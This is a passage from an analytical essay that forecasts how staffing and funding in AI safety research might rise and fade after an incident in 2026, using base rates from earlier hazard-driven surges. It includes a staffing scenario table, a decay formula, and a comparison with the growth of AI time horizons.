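Past surges are a better starting point for forecasts than a guess. They show how legislatures, universities and foundations respond to hazards, and these institutions will mostly handle AI with their usual budget cycles and hiring rules. The broader objection that AI is different in kind could be made against any comparison, so it doesn't justify rejecting every base rate. The response to AI could still be unprecedented, for example if AI systems started doing most of the safety research themselves, and past surges would then be a less useful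 guide.

### The reference class that fits

AI could be a continuing hazard, because developers keep releasing more capable systems and the danger therefore does not end with an incident. Research budgets for energy and AIDS took 8 to 30 years to halve. The excess over the pre-surge level fades sooner than the whole budget, so about ten years is a reasonable half-life for it.

Surges in AI safety work could also follow the pattern seen after outbreaks, because the public learns of the danger through separate events that leave the news within weeks. After recent outbreaks, funding halved in 0.8 to 4 years and the output of papers halved in 1.7 to 5.5 years, so about two years is a reasonable estimate of how long the excess from an AI safety surge would take to halve.

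Whether the surge in AI safety funding lasts may depend on how funders pay, since regular budgets outlasted emergency money after earlier events. Most of the new money is pledges for three to seven years and grants from a few donors, which looks more like outbreak funding or giving for nuclear security than like a regular budget. The government institutes are the main exception.

A string of incidents could still produce lasting effort. If each event adds an excess P, events come every T years and each excess has half-life h, then the excess just after an event settles at

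P ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/h))

If the excess has a half-life of two years, yearly incidents keep it at 3.4 times what one incident adds, and incidents every five years at 1.2 times. The formula assumes that every incident draws the same response, but the WHO's second emergencies give some reason to doubt that.

### Commercial money

AI companies profit from the technology that creates the hazard, which was not true of viruses or asteroids. They also have a business reason to pay for some safety work, because customers want a model that follows instructions, keeps data private and resists hackers. Spending on those problems should continue after public interest fades, for as long as AI products sell.

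Companies have less reason to pay to prevent rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. An analyst who sees "safety" spending rise therefore needs to know what the money is for. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, may be safety research or ordinary product development.

Relabelling staff could also greatly distort a headcount. If OpenAI described another 5% of its roughly 3,000 employees as safety staff, the field would gain 150 people on paper, more than McAleese counted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. A company can also lower the count by reassigning a safety team when its priorities change.

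### A worked forecast

McAleese's count of 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025 gives about 1,300 in July 2026 if the field grew by 25% a year, which is within the likely range of 18% to 40%. With t in years from July 2026, the baseline is

B(t) = 1,300 × 1.25^t

Suppose the break-ins set off a surge that peaks after two years, which is between the median times to peak for funding (one year) and staffing (three years). If the peak is R times the baseline B, the excess over the baseline at the peak is (R − 1) × B(2). The excess is half that one year after the break-ins, and it halves every h years after the peak.

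The low ratio, 1.2, comes from the two American regulators that added staff after an accident and a fraud. The middle ratio, 3.7, is the median for funding, and the high ratio, 9, comes from US civilian biodefence. Funding for US global health security rose three- to fourfold. Global health security and biodefence both started from budgets close to the $566 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, so they are fair comparisons in starting size.

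The totals add up the staff numbers each July from 2027 to 2031, which gives roughly the person-years of work.

| Case | Peak ratio | Staff in July 2028 | Five-year total, half-life 2 years | Five-year total, half-life 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 1 | 2,000 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| Low | 1.2 | 2,400 | 14,600 | 15,000 |
| Middle | 3.7 | 7,500 | 30,100 | 35,900 |
| High | 9 | 18,300 | 63,100 | 80,200 |

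The half-life hardly matters over five years. In the middle case, the long half-life adds only 19% to the total. It matters more afterwards, since in the same case 5,900 staff remain in 2031 with the short half-life and 8,400 with the long one.

The low surge would add 1,300 to 1,700 person-years, which would be almost impossible to tell from ordinary growth. Without a surge, the five-year total would be 11,000 person-years if the ordinary trend were 18% a year instead of 25%, and 19,900 if it were 40%.

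The middle and high cases probably overestimate staffing, because they assume that staff grow as fast as funding. If half of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 found full-time jobs in the field, and the next year's group did equally well, the field would have about 3,500 staff in July 2028, before subtracting departures. That is 1.7 times the trend and implies 18,000 to 19,600 person-years over five years. Experienced researchers from other fields could raise these numbers, but they would lose some impact by moving.

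The ratios for other hazards mostly assume a flat baseline. Under the same assumption, multiplying the 2026 staff of 1,300 by 3.7 gives 4,800 people in 2028 instead of 7,500, and a five-year total of 22,000 to 25,000.

The best single guess for staff seems to be a surge with a ratio near 1.7. Funding could rise much more, with the extra money going to computing, higher salaries or grants that funders struggle to hand out. Two of the seven WHO emergencies were followed by no rise, so the existing trend has perhaps a 25% chance of continuing without a surge.

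### What the forecast means for work done now

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, doubling these totals halves the value of extra work. Suppose dangerous AI arrives either in 2031, with Ord's one-in-five chance, or in 2038, his median, which stands in here for every later date. On the present trend, people will have done 13,300 person-years of work after July 2026 by 2031 and about 88,000 by 2038. An extra person-year now is therefore worth 6.6 times as much if AI arrives in 2031 as if it arrives in 2038.

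Weighted by probability, the value of direct work done now is 0.2 × 6.6 = 1.32 for the early date and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late one, so about 62% of the total comes from the one-in-five chance that AI arrives early. The calculation assumes steady 25% growth until 2038, which may be too fast. Slower growth would shrink the early date's share, as would counting the work done before 2026.

A person who expects a large inflow of people and funding has a good reason to leave some long-term research to later entrants, but not work that would be useful within a few years. It is harder to judge recruiting and training, which can produce many times the work put into them if AI comes late, but add less if a surge would have brought in the same people anyway.

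### The lag set against AI's pace

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If time horizons double every four months, they double six times, or grow 64-fold, during a surge that takes two years to peak. If a system can manage a 16-hour task when the incident happens, its successors would manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by the time effort peaks. Staffing took three years to peak after earlier events, and time horizons would grow 512-fold in that time.

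Most of the evidence for that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says the horizon doubles "roughly every four months", though it sells AI and so has an interest in fast progress.

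The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Over two years, doubling every 89 days gives a factor of nearly 300, while doubling every 196 days gives a factor of about 13.

A correction to METR's measurements in March 2026 cut recent models' values by up to 20%, and in May METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. The best systems have passed that point, so nobody can yet check whether the trend has held since.

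Ord questions how much the trend matters in practice. In December 2025 he estimated from one of METR's charts that o3, an OpenAI model, cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He warned that the OpenAI prices might be too high. If costs grow as fast as he suspects, ordinary use will fall further behind the trend. The danger may still keep up with it, because one expensive run could be enough to cause harm.

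The reliability of AI systems is also uncertain. In February 2026 Ord described two curves that fit the test results about equally well but differ 20-fold in the length of task they predict a system will complete 99% of the time. A business or an attacker that needs near-certain success therefore cannot work out when systems will be reliable enough from the length of task they complete 50% of the time.

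Even on the slow estimate, a grant written about today's agents will pay for papers that appear when agents are at least ten times more capable on this measure. Researchers who join because of the July break-ins will have trained on systems from 2026 and 2027. This is Ord's nearsightedness over two years instead of decades, and it should affect general methods less than fixes for particular models. AI tools could also make each safety researcher more productive, so the lag in output may be shorter than the lag in hiring.

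### Observations over the next two years

The size of any surge should be visible by November 2028, but its half-life will not be, because a surge that peaks in 2028 will barely have started to fall by then.

- A repeat of McAleese's 2025 count, with the same method, would test the inflow forecast. The present trend gives between 1,800 and 2,500 people in July 2028. A count of 3,500 or more, with the growth spread across many employers, would mean that later entrants can take over much of today's work.
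- The subjects of the new papers matter as much as their number. If work aimed directly at preventing catastrophe stays as rare as Silva found it while safety papers multiply, people doing that work now have little reason to expect replacements.
- Slow payment of the pledges made in September and October 2026 would support the forecast that help arrives late. So would a 2028 total from the main funders below the $1.4–1.9 billion expected for 2026, which would also suggest that the money is already fading.
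- The next serious incident will test whether repeated events still raise effort. A response smaller than the one after July 2026 would favour fading, and an equal or larger one would make AI look more like a continuing hazard.
- A result far outside the earlier ranges would favour the view that AI has no precedent. Examples would be funding above nine times its trend, or much more safety research from a field that had hardly grown because AI systems were doing the work.
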